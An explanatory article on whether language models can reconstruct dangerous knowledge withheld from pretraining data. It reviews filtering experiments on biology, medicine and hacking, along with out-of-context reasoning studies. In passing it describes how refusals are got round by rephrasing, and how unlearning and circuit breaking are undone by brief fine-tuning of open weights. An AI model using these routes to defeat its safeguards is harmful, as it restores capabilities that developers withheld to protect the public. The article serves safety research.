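# Can an AI model reconstruct dangerous knowledge that was withheld from its training data?

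## What it means to withhold knowledge from a model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast collections of text. Some of that text covers virology, chemistry or computer security in enough detail to help someone do serious harm. A developer can remove those documents before training to try to keep the model from passing the information on. Textbooks, laboratory manuals and ordinary program code stay in, because a model trained without them would be of little use. A skilled reader might be able to work out some of the missing information from what remains. The questions are whether a language model can do the same and how a developer would find out.

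### Pretraining, fine-tuning and filtering

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the strengths of the connections inside its network) when its predictions are inaccurate. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

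Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It can add knowledge, as when a developer trains a general model on a large set of radiological images, or change behaviour, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, and the public can download the weights of open-weight models.

Data filtering removes text on a target subject before training. The crudest filter looks for forbidden words. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) added a second stage. Documents with two or more words from a blocklist went to a classifier, a small model that scored how likely the text was to belong to the target subject, and the team excluded those above a set score from the training data. About 92 per cent of documents passed the word check and skipped the classifier. Filters can also remove parts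 of a document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens (words or pieces of words) and kept the rest of the text. They targeted medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and wanted the model to retain its knowledge of biology.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most safeguards of this kind act on a model that already has the knowledge. A developer can train the model to refuse, but users find phrasings that get round the refusal. A developer can also try "unlearning", which trains the model to suppress what it knows, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) notes that fine-tuning can rapidly undo this and that filtering the training data is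 more resistant to fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford conclude more generally that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pretrained model has it. The risk is greater with open weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Withholding the material from training should leave no suppressed knowledge for anyone to recover.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) names OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that filter their pretraining data. But when O'Brien and colleagues surveyed developers' announcements about filtering in 2025, no developer had given precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it had checked the result. Outsiders therefore cannot learn much about withheld knowledge by studying commercial models, and have to train their own.

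Experiments usually compare two models. A *never-exposed model* is trained from scratch on data from which its makers meant to remove all documents on a target subject. Its *unfiltered twin* has the same design and length of training, but its data still contains those documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained every model on 550 billion tokens, so their filtered models went through the remaining text slightly more than once. The text left after filtering includes *adjacent data*, which is permitted material on related subjects such as general biology or ordinary code.

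### Removing the statements and leaving the evidence

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) opens by asking whether a model could infer a hazardous fact after a developer has redacted every statement of it from the training data. Implicit evidence of the fact may remain, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. The paper also asks whether a model could infer the fact from this evidence without writing out any reasoning.

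As a harmless example, suppose F is the fact that a certain museum closes on Mondays. The filter removes the museum's web page, the guidebook entry and every other sentence that states the closing day. The training data still contains a few thousand visitors' dated diaries and photo captions, and none of the dates is a Monday. Together these are nearly enough to establish F, although no single diary reveals it.

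Even in this example, it can be hard to separate documents that state the withheld fact from documents that only provide evidence for it. One diary might read "Monday, doors locked again". A filter that looks for opening hours would miss this entry, and whether the entry should be removed depends on how precisely the developer defined what to withhold. The same problem arises with hazardous subjects, and is probably worse there, because so much of the relevant science is dual-use.

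Treutlein and colleagues got models to infer unstated facts in simple artificial tasks. But they thought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models of the time, were unlikely to do this in settings that matter for safety, which would require far more complex reasoning. That judgement may not hold for stronger models.

### Never saw, cannot recall, cannot do

People who say that a model "doesn't know" a subject may mean any of these:

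1. *The model never saw the documents.* This is a claim about the training data, and the way to check it is to search the data.
2. *The model cannot recall the fact.* This is a claim about what happens when someone asks directly and gives no help.
3. *The model cannot do the task under serious elicitation.* Elicitation is effort spent to bring out the best performance a model is capable of: worked examples in the prompt, room to reason, search tools, fine-tuning.

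Each of these can be true without the others. A model that has undergone unlearning was trained on the documents but fails to recall them, yet O'Brien and colleagues report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid existing techniques for suppressing knowledge. A small model may have been trained on all the documents and still be unable to use what they contain. Rathi and Radford found that all but their largest models, even without filtering, were too weak on medical multiple-choice questions to show whether filtering had made a difference. A filtered model's failure is therefore evidence about the filter only if its unfiltered twin succeeds.

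A model that never saw harmful documents may still be able to perform a harmful task, because safe data alone can support it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains why complete filtering does not rule this out. If $D_H$ is the sample of harmful documents and $\Theta$ the trained weights, complete filtering reduces their mutual information to zero, $I(D_H; \Theta) = 0$, so inspecting the weights reveals nothing about which harmful documents were in the sample. But mutual information does not measure how much the safe data supports the harmful task.

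The phrase "never saw" is also ambiguous. Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens. One replaces the forbidden words with a blank marker, while the other leaves them in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them. They warn that a model might still form useful internal representations of the words under the second method, so only the first fits the strict meaning of "never exposed".

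Fine-tuning complicates the claim about elicitation, because fine-tuning a never-exposed model on the withheld documents teaches it, and almost any model will eventually learn something. Glarou and Jaggi therefore measure how many tokens of medical text a model needs before it predicts such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. On this view, saying that a model "cannot do" something always assumes a limit on how much fine-tuning it gets, even when the limit is unstated.

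### Where a right answer can come from

If a never-exposed model correctly answers a question about the withheld subject, the most likely mundane explanation is *leakage*: the filter missed some target documents or passages, so the model did see them. Bengio and colleagues expect some leakage because filters make errors, the internet is multilingual, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context. *Beyond Data Filtering* emphasizes the difficulty of labeling documents well at scale. Even very small leaks can be enough. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French. Those documents contained occasional quoted French phrases, and an observer who didn't know this might have concluded that the model had inferred French without seeing any.

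*Reconstruction*, the case of real interest, means arriving at withheld knowledge from adjacent data, without leakage. Reconstruction and leakage look the same from outside, because in both cases the model produces the fact without help from the prompt. Comparing the model with its unfiltered twin doesn't distinguish them either. Only the training data can show whether a passage slipped through, and no one can be certain that a search of several hundred billion tokens has found every possible paraphrase of a fact.

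A model can also answer correctly by luck or by a shortcut, without having the knowledge being tested. Many museums close on Mondays, so a model that has read nothing about a particular museum may still guess its closing day. Multiple-choice tests make this problem worse. Researchers use WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge. Each question has four options, so blind guessing should score 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46 per cent. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately falsified biology texts, expecting the scores to fall, but the scores often rose.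 They suspect the texts made the models familiar enough with biological vocabulary to exploit the test.

Finally, the answer may be in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models with and without the abstract attached. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. A search tool has the same effect, since it adds retrieved pages to the prompt. Good answers under these conditions are little evidence of what the model itself knows, but they do matter for what a user can do with it. Even so, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could often have looked the information up directly.

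### Routes to reconstruction

Reconstruction is of interest partly because it may leave no trace. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) gives the example of asking a model to say immediately who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. If it replies "Camilo José Cela", it has presumably combined two facts (Swift was born in 1989, and Cela won in 1989) without writing either down. Evans calls this *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model reaches a conclusion from material in its training data, and neither the material nor the reasoning steps appear in the prompt or the answer.

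A question that requires two or more separately learned facts, like this one, is a *multi-hop question*. The model might know that the city runs the museum and that the city closes all its museums on Mondays. The *deductive closure* of a set of facts is everything that follows from them by a given set of rules, and it limits what a model could in principle work out by combining those facts.

A model working from the diaries instead infers one unstated fact from many training documents that each give only indirect evidence of it. Treutlein and colleagues call this *inductive out-of-context reasoning*. A scientific model that learned from protein sequences or molecules may also predict correctly for a kind of case that its makers held back. Finally, a model may work out the answer in a *chain of thought* when someone asks. This is the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and people can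 at least partly inspect it.

### People have done it

In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical training, proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. He worked from published papers, without treating anyone or running an experiment. *EpiphaNet*, a paper on a later discovery tool, describes the steps. A search on Raynaud's turned up a few reports that patients had unusually viscous blood and stiff red cells. Swanson then searched the literature on blood, leaving out any title that referred to Raynaud's, and found that dietary fish oil lowers viscosity and makes red cells more flexible. The literature linked the disease (A) to the state of the blood (B), and the state of the blood to fish oil (C), but nobody had connected A to C.

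Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a later account of his ideas, explains it as published knowledge buried in separate fields, whose researchers are unaware of one another and whose literatures have no articles in common. The case is a clean example for the present question because the link was not in the literature, so Swanson could not have picked it up from a stray sentence.

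Swanson could still have been wrong. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989) gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil without telling them which. In the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, benefited, but those with the secondary form, which accompanies another disease, did not. Swanson's inference therefore held for only one of the two forms, and it took a clinical trial to show which. A model may likewise reconstruct a withheld fact correctly but have no way to confirm it.

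A conclusion that can be reached from known facts can also be hard to pick out from the other candidates. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network of some 112,800 biomedical terms from nearly 13 million article records and looked at every pair that shared neighbours but never appeared together. Most terms were indirectly linked to most of the network. When Wren ranked the terms connected with Raynaud's by the number of neighbours they shared with it, fish oil came 1,025th, and a more refined measure put it 1,512th.

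Wren also describes Swanson's method differently from *EpiphaNet*, as one in which the searcher proposes both ends, A and C, and then looks for what connects them. That is much easier, because a user who asks a model whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's has already chosen both ends, and the model only has to check the connection. Swanson also had the articles in front of him while he worked, so what he did is closer to a model reasoning at length with a search tool than to one combining facts from memory without writing out its reasoning.

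Knowing that an answer exists helps in the same way. The National Security Archive (2025) has documented the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s from declassified papers. An American weapons laboratory had a few young physicists try to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources, and in about three years they had a "credible" design on paper. Unlike the scientists of the Second World War, they knew from the start that such a weapon could be built. They also came from the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

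## What language models still know after filtering

The most direct way to find out whether a language model can fill a gap in its training data is to train one without that data and then test it. Few groups have published such an experiment, since it takes at least two full training runs. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, on biology, weapons-related science and medicine. In all three, filtering lowered scores on the withheld subject. It is harder to say how much knowledge remained, and estimates depend heavily on how the researchers questioned the model.

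### A biology filter and what it removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The first 500 billion tokens of training data came from about 410 million web documents. The final 50 billion contained more scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and worked questions, so that the unfiltered version would learn enough biology to make the comparison worthwhile. The team stopped training once that version passed 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio.

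To build the blocklist, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that WMDP-Bio had labelled as on target, and the team kept the 6,178 terms that were specific enough to the subject. Their "strong" filter removed every document containing two or more of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the final stage. The "weak" filter worked the same way during pretraining. In the final stage, it sent the flagged documents to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them, so only 4.96 per cent of that stage's documents were removed.

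Both filters removed far more than they needed to. Even the classifier rejected, for example, an encyclopedia article on a college basketball tournament that Covid-19 had cut short and a news report about oil prices. The team preferred removing harmless documents to leaving dangerous ones in.

The labelled papers include some that the question writers used as sources, so the filter targeted material the test was based on. A developer who has to guess what a future attacker will want to know would not have that advantage.

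### Three readings of the same test

The strongly filtered model scored about 40 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio test, where blind guessing would give 25 per cent. That gap overstates how much of the withheld knowledge the model kept, because shortcuts inflate scores on this test. O'Brien and colleagues screened the questions with three larger models, which scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown only the answer options. All three answered the same 405 questions correctly, and the other 868 make up the shortcut-resistant subset.

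The fill-in version has 1,076 questions. The researchers give the model only the question, then calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation, adjusting for length. They count the most probable answer as the model's choice.

| Version of WMDP-Bio (chance is 25%) | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
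| The 405 questions answerable from the options alone | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| The other 868 questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Fill-in version | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

The filtered models did best on items that a model can get right without reading the question. On the fill-in version, they scored at or very near chance.

That leaves roughly ten points above chance on the 868 shortcut-resistant questions. Some of that margin probably still comes from test-taking skill. The team removed a question only if all three larger models answered it correctly from the options alone, so many questions that one or two of them could answer this way stayed in. Subtracting the 405 removed questions from the models' published totals shows that they still get between 27 and 34 per cent of the remaining questions right without seeing the question text. The real baseline for this subset is therefore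 somewhat above 25 per cent, and the filtered models score not far above it.

A filtered model might also do badly because it has seen fewer exam-style biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning the twin and the weakly filtered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had first screened with the blocklist. Both models gained about two points on the shortcut-resistant subset, and the gap between them stayed the same.

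The knowledge might also be present but suppressed, as it is after unlearning. To test this, the team compared filtering with "circuit breaking", a method that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of unwanted topics. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia text with no particular connection to biology. The circuit-broken models rapidly recovered their biology scores, but the filtered models' scores did not change, as one would expect if there was nothing to recover.

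### How low is chance?

A score at chance sounds like complete ignorance, but the fill-in test could not have detected very much knowledge in the first place. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers, its expected score is

$$s = k + 0.25\,(1 - k), \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

By this estimate, the unfiltered twin, which scored 36.3 per cent, answered only about 15 per cent of the questions from knowledge, and the strongly filtered model answered none that way. With 1,076 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, so the true share could be as high as about 3 per cent for the strongly filtered model and about 6 per cent for the weakly filtered one. These figures are rough because a model that lacks the knowledge doesn't guess evenly among the options and may favour answers that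 sound familiar.

The larger limitation is that the unfiltered model used for comparison knew relatively little. O'Brien and colleagues ran the same test on other open-weight models of about that size, trained on far more text, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 46.3 per cent. If the unfiltered model had known more, filtering would have had more knowledge to remove, and the researchers would have had a better chance of seeing the filtered model recover some of it.

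### How much general biology survived

If a filter removed general biology along with the target knowledge, a low score would not show whether a model can reconstruct that knowledge, because the model would have nothing to reconstruct it from. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The twin scored 44.9 per cent overall, the weakly filtered model 44.8 and the strongly filtered model 43.2. The researchers looked separately at high-school and college biology, leaving out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with the target. They chart those results without giving the numbers, and describe filtering's effect on general abilities as minor.

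The weak filter may have had a better result partly because the team replaced the documents it removed. The replacements were documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the final stage of training about the same.

The other studies found much the same pattern. When Rathi and Radford withheld medical text from training, their model did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other sciences. So these models still had plenty of data from related fields, although a model that scores 45 per cent on MMLU has only a modest grasp of most subjects.

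### Anthropic's 33 per cent

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To remove documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the researchers fine-tuned a small language model to score every document for harmfulness and discarded those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered data came from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. The researchers give the models' size only as "medium".

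Their headline result is a 33 per cent reduction in harmful knowledge. On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the wider test to which WMDP-Bio belongs, the score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, a drop of 2.9 points. The 33 per cent is a share of the twin's margin above the 25 per cent that guessing would give:

$$\frac{33.7 - 30.8}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 0.33.$$

The filtered model kept two-thirds of its unfiltered twin's margin. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 46 per cent of the margin on the full test and all of it on the fill-in version.

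The study does not show that Anthropic's model reconstructed the missing two-thirds. The twin scored less than nine points above chance, and the study has no shortcut-resistant subset or fill-in version, so an unknown part of the remaining margin may have nothing to do with weapons knowledge. Chen and colleagues also chose a cautious threshold, which lets more target documents through than a strict one would. At that threshold, none of their tests of harmless abilities, including chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, showed a significant drop.

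### What gets past a filter

A developer can measure a filter's errors on labelled documents, but not easily on the training data itself. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist caught 98 per cent of the target documents in a held-out set of labelled papers. They did not measure its accuracy on the training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. If 1 per cent of a collection of 410 million documents were on target, a filter that missed 2 per cent of those would leave about 80,000 in the collection. The true miss rate could well be higher, since the labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, and the same facts can appear in lecture transcripts, news articles or exam questions. The team had a language model rewrite papers in some of these styles to make the classifier's training data more varied.

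Anthropic's experiment shows that a good result on labelled documents can be misleading. Chen and colleagues had no labelled data, so they used a Claude model to write harmful and harmless examples. The best classifier on these was a large model prompted to flag harmful content. It was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they used it only to recheck documents that the small classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

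Some of the targeted knowledge also gets through in documents about other subjects. In the web text that Rathi and Radford used, about 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. Many had just a few, such as a sentence about food poisoning in an article on growing vegetables. A document filter has to discard the whole article or let the sentence through. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

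### Removing medical tokens

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. To get examples of medical and non-medical tokens in context, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which respond to medical content. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two medical features, extended the marks to neighbouring tokens to catch whole phrases, and trained a small classifier on the result. They then ran this classifier over the training data.

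They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and mainly measured each one's loss, or prediction error, on medical research articles. They compared filtered and unfiltered models by "compute slowdown", which is the computation used to train a filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000 when they replaced medical tokens with a blank marker, and about 30 when they removed whole documents.

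"Thousands" is probably a safer reading than the exact figure of 7,000. In this series, the amount of training data grows with the size of the model, so computation grows roughly with the square of the size, and the largest model used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computation would be smaller than any in the series, so the figure seems to depend on extending the trend line below the smallest model.

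Loss is also an indirect measure of knowledge. A model that has never had to predict the word "catheter" will have a high loss on medical articles even if it has worked out what the device does. Rathi and Radford acknowledge a version of this problem, and they also tested the largest models with questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On common health questions, another language model rated the token-filtered models' answers about a tenth as correct as the twin's.

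Some of the wrong answers look like failed attempts at reconstruction. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C, apparently using the everyday meaning of the word. Another attributed botulism, a form of food poisoning, to bullying, peer pressure and social media, perhaps guessing only from the word's sound. Both answers were fluent, and neither would have helped a user who knew no medicine to spot the mistake.

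The filtered models still represented medical tokens differently from other tokens. Rathi and Radford showed this by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell the two apart. The probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on the twin, and the small difference shrank as the models grew. Telling neurology from infectious disease was much harder with the token-filtered models. The researchers suspect these models separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which doesn't require knowing what the unfamiliar ones mean.

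### Whether larger models fill the gap

In Rathi and Radford's series of models, the slowdown from filtering grew with model size, for both token and document filtering. It would have shrunk if larger models needed the missing documents less because they could infer more from the same adjacent data. The result is evidence against the concern that filtering works on small models only because they are bad at inference.

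This is good evidence against the fear over the range they tested, but it concerns the *gap* between filtered and unfiltered models. Suppose, as they found, that loss on medical text falls roughly as a power of computation, with exponent $\alpha$ for unfiltered models and a smaller exponent $\beta$ for filtered ones:

$$L_b(C) = a_b\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_f(C) = a_f\,C^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta < \alpha.$$

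Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C}{C_b} = \left(\frac{a_f}{a_b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

The slowdown grows with $C$ whenever $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. But as long as $\beta$ is above zero, the filtered models also improve at medical text, only more slowly than their twins. A widening gap is little reassurance to a developer worried about an absolute level of danger if the filtered model is still approaching that level. The trend also doesn't show whether the filtered models improve through leakage, better inference or simply better command of English.

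Another of their results, however, suggests that filtering might work less well on larger models. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned filtered models on medical text, larger models needed less of it, as a proportion of their original training, to catch up with matching unfiltered models. They note that if a filter lets through a fixed share of target text, a large enough model might learn the subject from that share alone. They warn that the trend could turn "U-shaped", with filtering becoming more effective up to some size and less effective beyond it.

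A filtered model can catch up after training on very little text. Glarou and Jaggi found that their largest filtered model, with about a billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, about the length of one book, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 305 million tokens of on-target papers, and the models still did worse than the unfiltered twin on WMDP-Bio. Much of this difference is probably because the studies used different measures. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles, which lowers its loss, but answering questions takes specific facts. For the same reason, a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't necessarily mean 7,000 times less knowledge.

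Filter errors also mattered in the original training. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Starting the filter 40 per cent of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, but the models trained with it still scored around chance on the medical exams.

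### Evidence from larger models

The scaling series ends at 1.8 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues' models are nearly four times larger, but they are all one size, so they can't show a trend with size. The compute contract for their training runs came to $476,000, so repeating the experiment at many sizes would have been difficult. In October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* still cited Rathi and Radford as the most relevant work on how filtering scales. Glarou and Jaggi caution that their trends may not extend to larger models or to hazardous subjects.

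Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, reported for Reuters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a commercial open-weight model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. It is more than 400 times the size of the models in the biology experiment. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training text and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures. The filtered model also did better than Moonshot's previous model.

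This effect appears much weaker than in the small models, as one would expect if a large model could rebuild hacking skills from ordinary programming. But the filter could just as well have been narrow or leaky. Moonshot's test is private, and the reports do not establish that the company trained the two versions separately from scratch. Hacking may also be unusually hard to withhold, since finding a flaw in a program draws on the same skills as fixing one.

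O'Brien (2026), who led the work on the biology filter, called Moonshot's results "pretty weak" in a forum post that autumn. O'Brien also worried that the 2025 paper had presented too optimistic a view, and predicted that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". This prediction was based mainly on attackers' ability to fine-tune an open-weight model on the missing material or put it in the prompt, not on a finding that larger models reconstruct what they never saw. In an earlier post, O'Brien had found it hard to reconcile the positive results from the biology filter and from Anthropic with negative ones from OpenAI.

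### What scores at chance show about reconstruction

When a filtered model gives a right answer, it is hard to tell whether it reconstructed the knowledge or learned it from leaked data. A score at chance is easier to interpret, because it means leakage and reconstruction together produced nothing the test could detect. The fill-in result is therefore the best evidence so far on whether models of this size reconstruct withheld biology when asked directly. The models had most of general biology, and perhaps some leaked papers, but did no better than guessing. Any reconstruction was too small or too rare to show up in about a thousand questions.

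The multiple-choice results are less clear. Partial inference from general biology could enable a model to pick the right answer from four options, even if the model would not favour that answer unprompted. Shortcuts could produce the same few points, and the published scores do not separate the two explanations.

Stephen Casper, who led the work with O'Brien, drew a stronger conclusion. He said in a University of Oxford statement that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The scores don't fully support that claim. The model kept its general biology knowledge, which is at least a possible basis, and it could use relevant information supplied in the prompt.

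The type of question also matters. Some WMDP-Bio questions ask what a particular experiment found, which textbook biology can't answer. Others ask for an explanation that a good student might work out from general principles. An average over both kinds could hide some success on the second. The questions also use the field's vocabulary, much of which the blocklist had targeted. A reader of O'Brien's original announcement suggested describing what a thing does without naming it. A model that had worked out a mechanism but never learned its name might do better on such questions.

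Another reader thought that a model so easily kept ignorant could not be very smart, since anyone who knew enough chemistry and biology would infer what was missing. That is probably fair for these models. They had no training in reasoning at length, and the fill-in test didn't allow it. A matching model trained on all the documents knew perhaps one answer in seven. A model that learns so little from explicit statements is unlikely to infer much from indirect evidence.

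## Inferring an unstated fact from many scattered hints

The filtered biology models did no better than guessing on the hardest version of their test, but nobody knows how many hints about the withheld facts remained in their training data, and there may have been very few. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by planting the hints themselves. Treutlein and colleagues picked a fact, used a program to write thousands of documents that each depended on it without stating it, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on those documents. Because a program wrote every document, the team could be certain that none gave the answer away, so a correct answer could not come from leakage.

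### Hidden value, documents, questions

Call the hidden fact $z$. One procedure, $\varphi_T$, turns $z$ into training documents, and another, $\varphi_E$, turns it into a set $Q$ of test questions:

$$d_1, d_2, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z), \qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z).$$

The questions must take a different form from the documents, and a model should do well on them only if it has learned $z$. At test time, the prompt contains none of the training documents, and the model must answer without writing out any reasoning. In the museum example, $z$ is the closing day, each $d_i$ is one visitor's diary, and a suitable question is which day a school party should avoid visiting.

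Some of the questions only require the model to state $z$. Others require it to combine $z$ with something it learned in pretraining, and these better test whether it can use the hidden fact.

### Five disguised cities

In the best known of the study's five tasks, $z$ is the identity of a city. The model is trained on documents about "City 50337", which is Paris, though none of them identifies it. São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos have their own codes. A document might place City 50337 about 16,900 kilometres from Sydney or north of Kinshasa. About half of the documents give distances, and the rest give compass directions.

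The team compared each disguised city with 500 others, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that the model could not identify it from a close neighbour. They also shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it, so that the model could not match it to a memorised figure. They wrote each comparison as two kinds of statement, with five phrasings of each, which made 5,000 documents per city. Comparisons among the disguised cities added another 45 per city, for a total of 25,225 documents across all of them. Geometry requires far fewer, since three exact distances usually fix a point on the globe.

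After one pass through these documents, GPT-3.5 could estimate the distance to far-off cities it had not seen in training with an average error of 283 kilometres. It correctly named the city a code stood for 56 per cent of the time when given no options to choose from. The team also asked it about local food, offering one right dish and four wrong ones. For Paris, the right dish might be boeuf bourguignon and a wrong one might be beef Wellington. When all the wrong dishes came from nearby countries, the model put an average probability of 57 per cent on the right one, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. This is a multi-hop question because the model has to get from the code to the country and then to the dish.

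Paris is a natural guess for any unnamed city, so some right answers could be luck. As a baseline, the team shuffled the codes and measured how often the model answered "Paris" when asked about any of the disguised cities. A model that always answered "Paris" would only match this baseline, and one that named the five cities at random would be right about a fifth of the time. GPT-3.5 consistently beat the baseline. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the team instead used the model's scores before fine-tuning as the baseline.

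The task is easier than it sounds, for two reasons. Every prompt began by explaining that a GPS company gives cities around the world ID numbers and that the assistant has access to their real names, so the model knew from the start that there was a city to identify. The team also chose all five cities because they are famous, and the model tended to pick familiar places even when the evidence pointed to less familiar ones. When the team tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

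### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks replace geography with probability, arithmetic and logic.

| Task | Example of a hidden value | Example of one document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | City 50337 is Paris | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | 25,225 |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads 80% of the time | KLS landed heads | 6,000 |
| Functions | f(x) is x/3, rounded down | f(19) = 6 | 96,000 |
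| Mixture of functions | The two rules in use are x − 1 and 3x | 76 → 75, 45 → 44, −19 → −20 | 6,000 |
| Parity | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | X1 + X2 + X3 is odd | 32,000 |

The coin task shows most clearly that a model can pool evidence, because each document records a single flip. Treutlein and colleagues worked out how many flips even an ideal observer would need to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that does so 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the observer counts $H$ heads in $n$ flips and answers "0.8" whenever $H$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. If both coins are equally likely, the chance of a mistake is

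$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H \ge \tau \mid 0.7) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(H < \tau \mid 0.8).$$

Even with the best threshold, it takes 122 flips to bring this below 10 per cent and 200 to bring it below 5.

The models combined the evidence from separate flips, but they were poor at reporting the result. When the team asked them to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model favoured 0.8, whichever coin it had trained on. Those trained on the 0.8 coin favoured it more strongly, and from this difference alone the team could correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Someone who put the question to only one model could not have learned which coin it had trained on, even though the information was in its weights. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90 per cent of the time for a coin that landed heads 80 per cent of the time in the training data.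 GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones, but GPT-3.5 could not.

The functions task refers to 19 simple rules only by random six-letter names. About half of the documents apply a single rule to one number and give the output, and the other half are exercises that combine or adjust some of the rules. GPT-3.5 could then write a correct definition in code for most of the rules. It could also give an input that would produce a stated output, although models often fail to reverse facts they have learned in one direction. Its accuracy varied oddly between rules. It defined x − 1 correctly about 65 per cent of the time but almost never defined x + 5 correctly, often giving x + 2 or x + 3 instead. In a separate run with larger constants, it did well even on x + 883.

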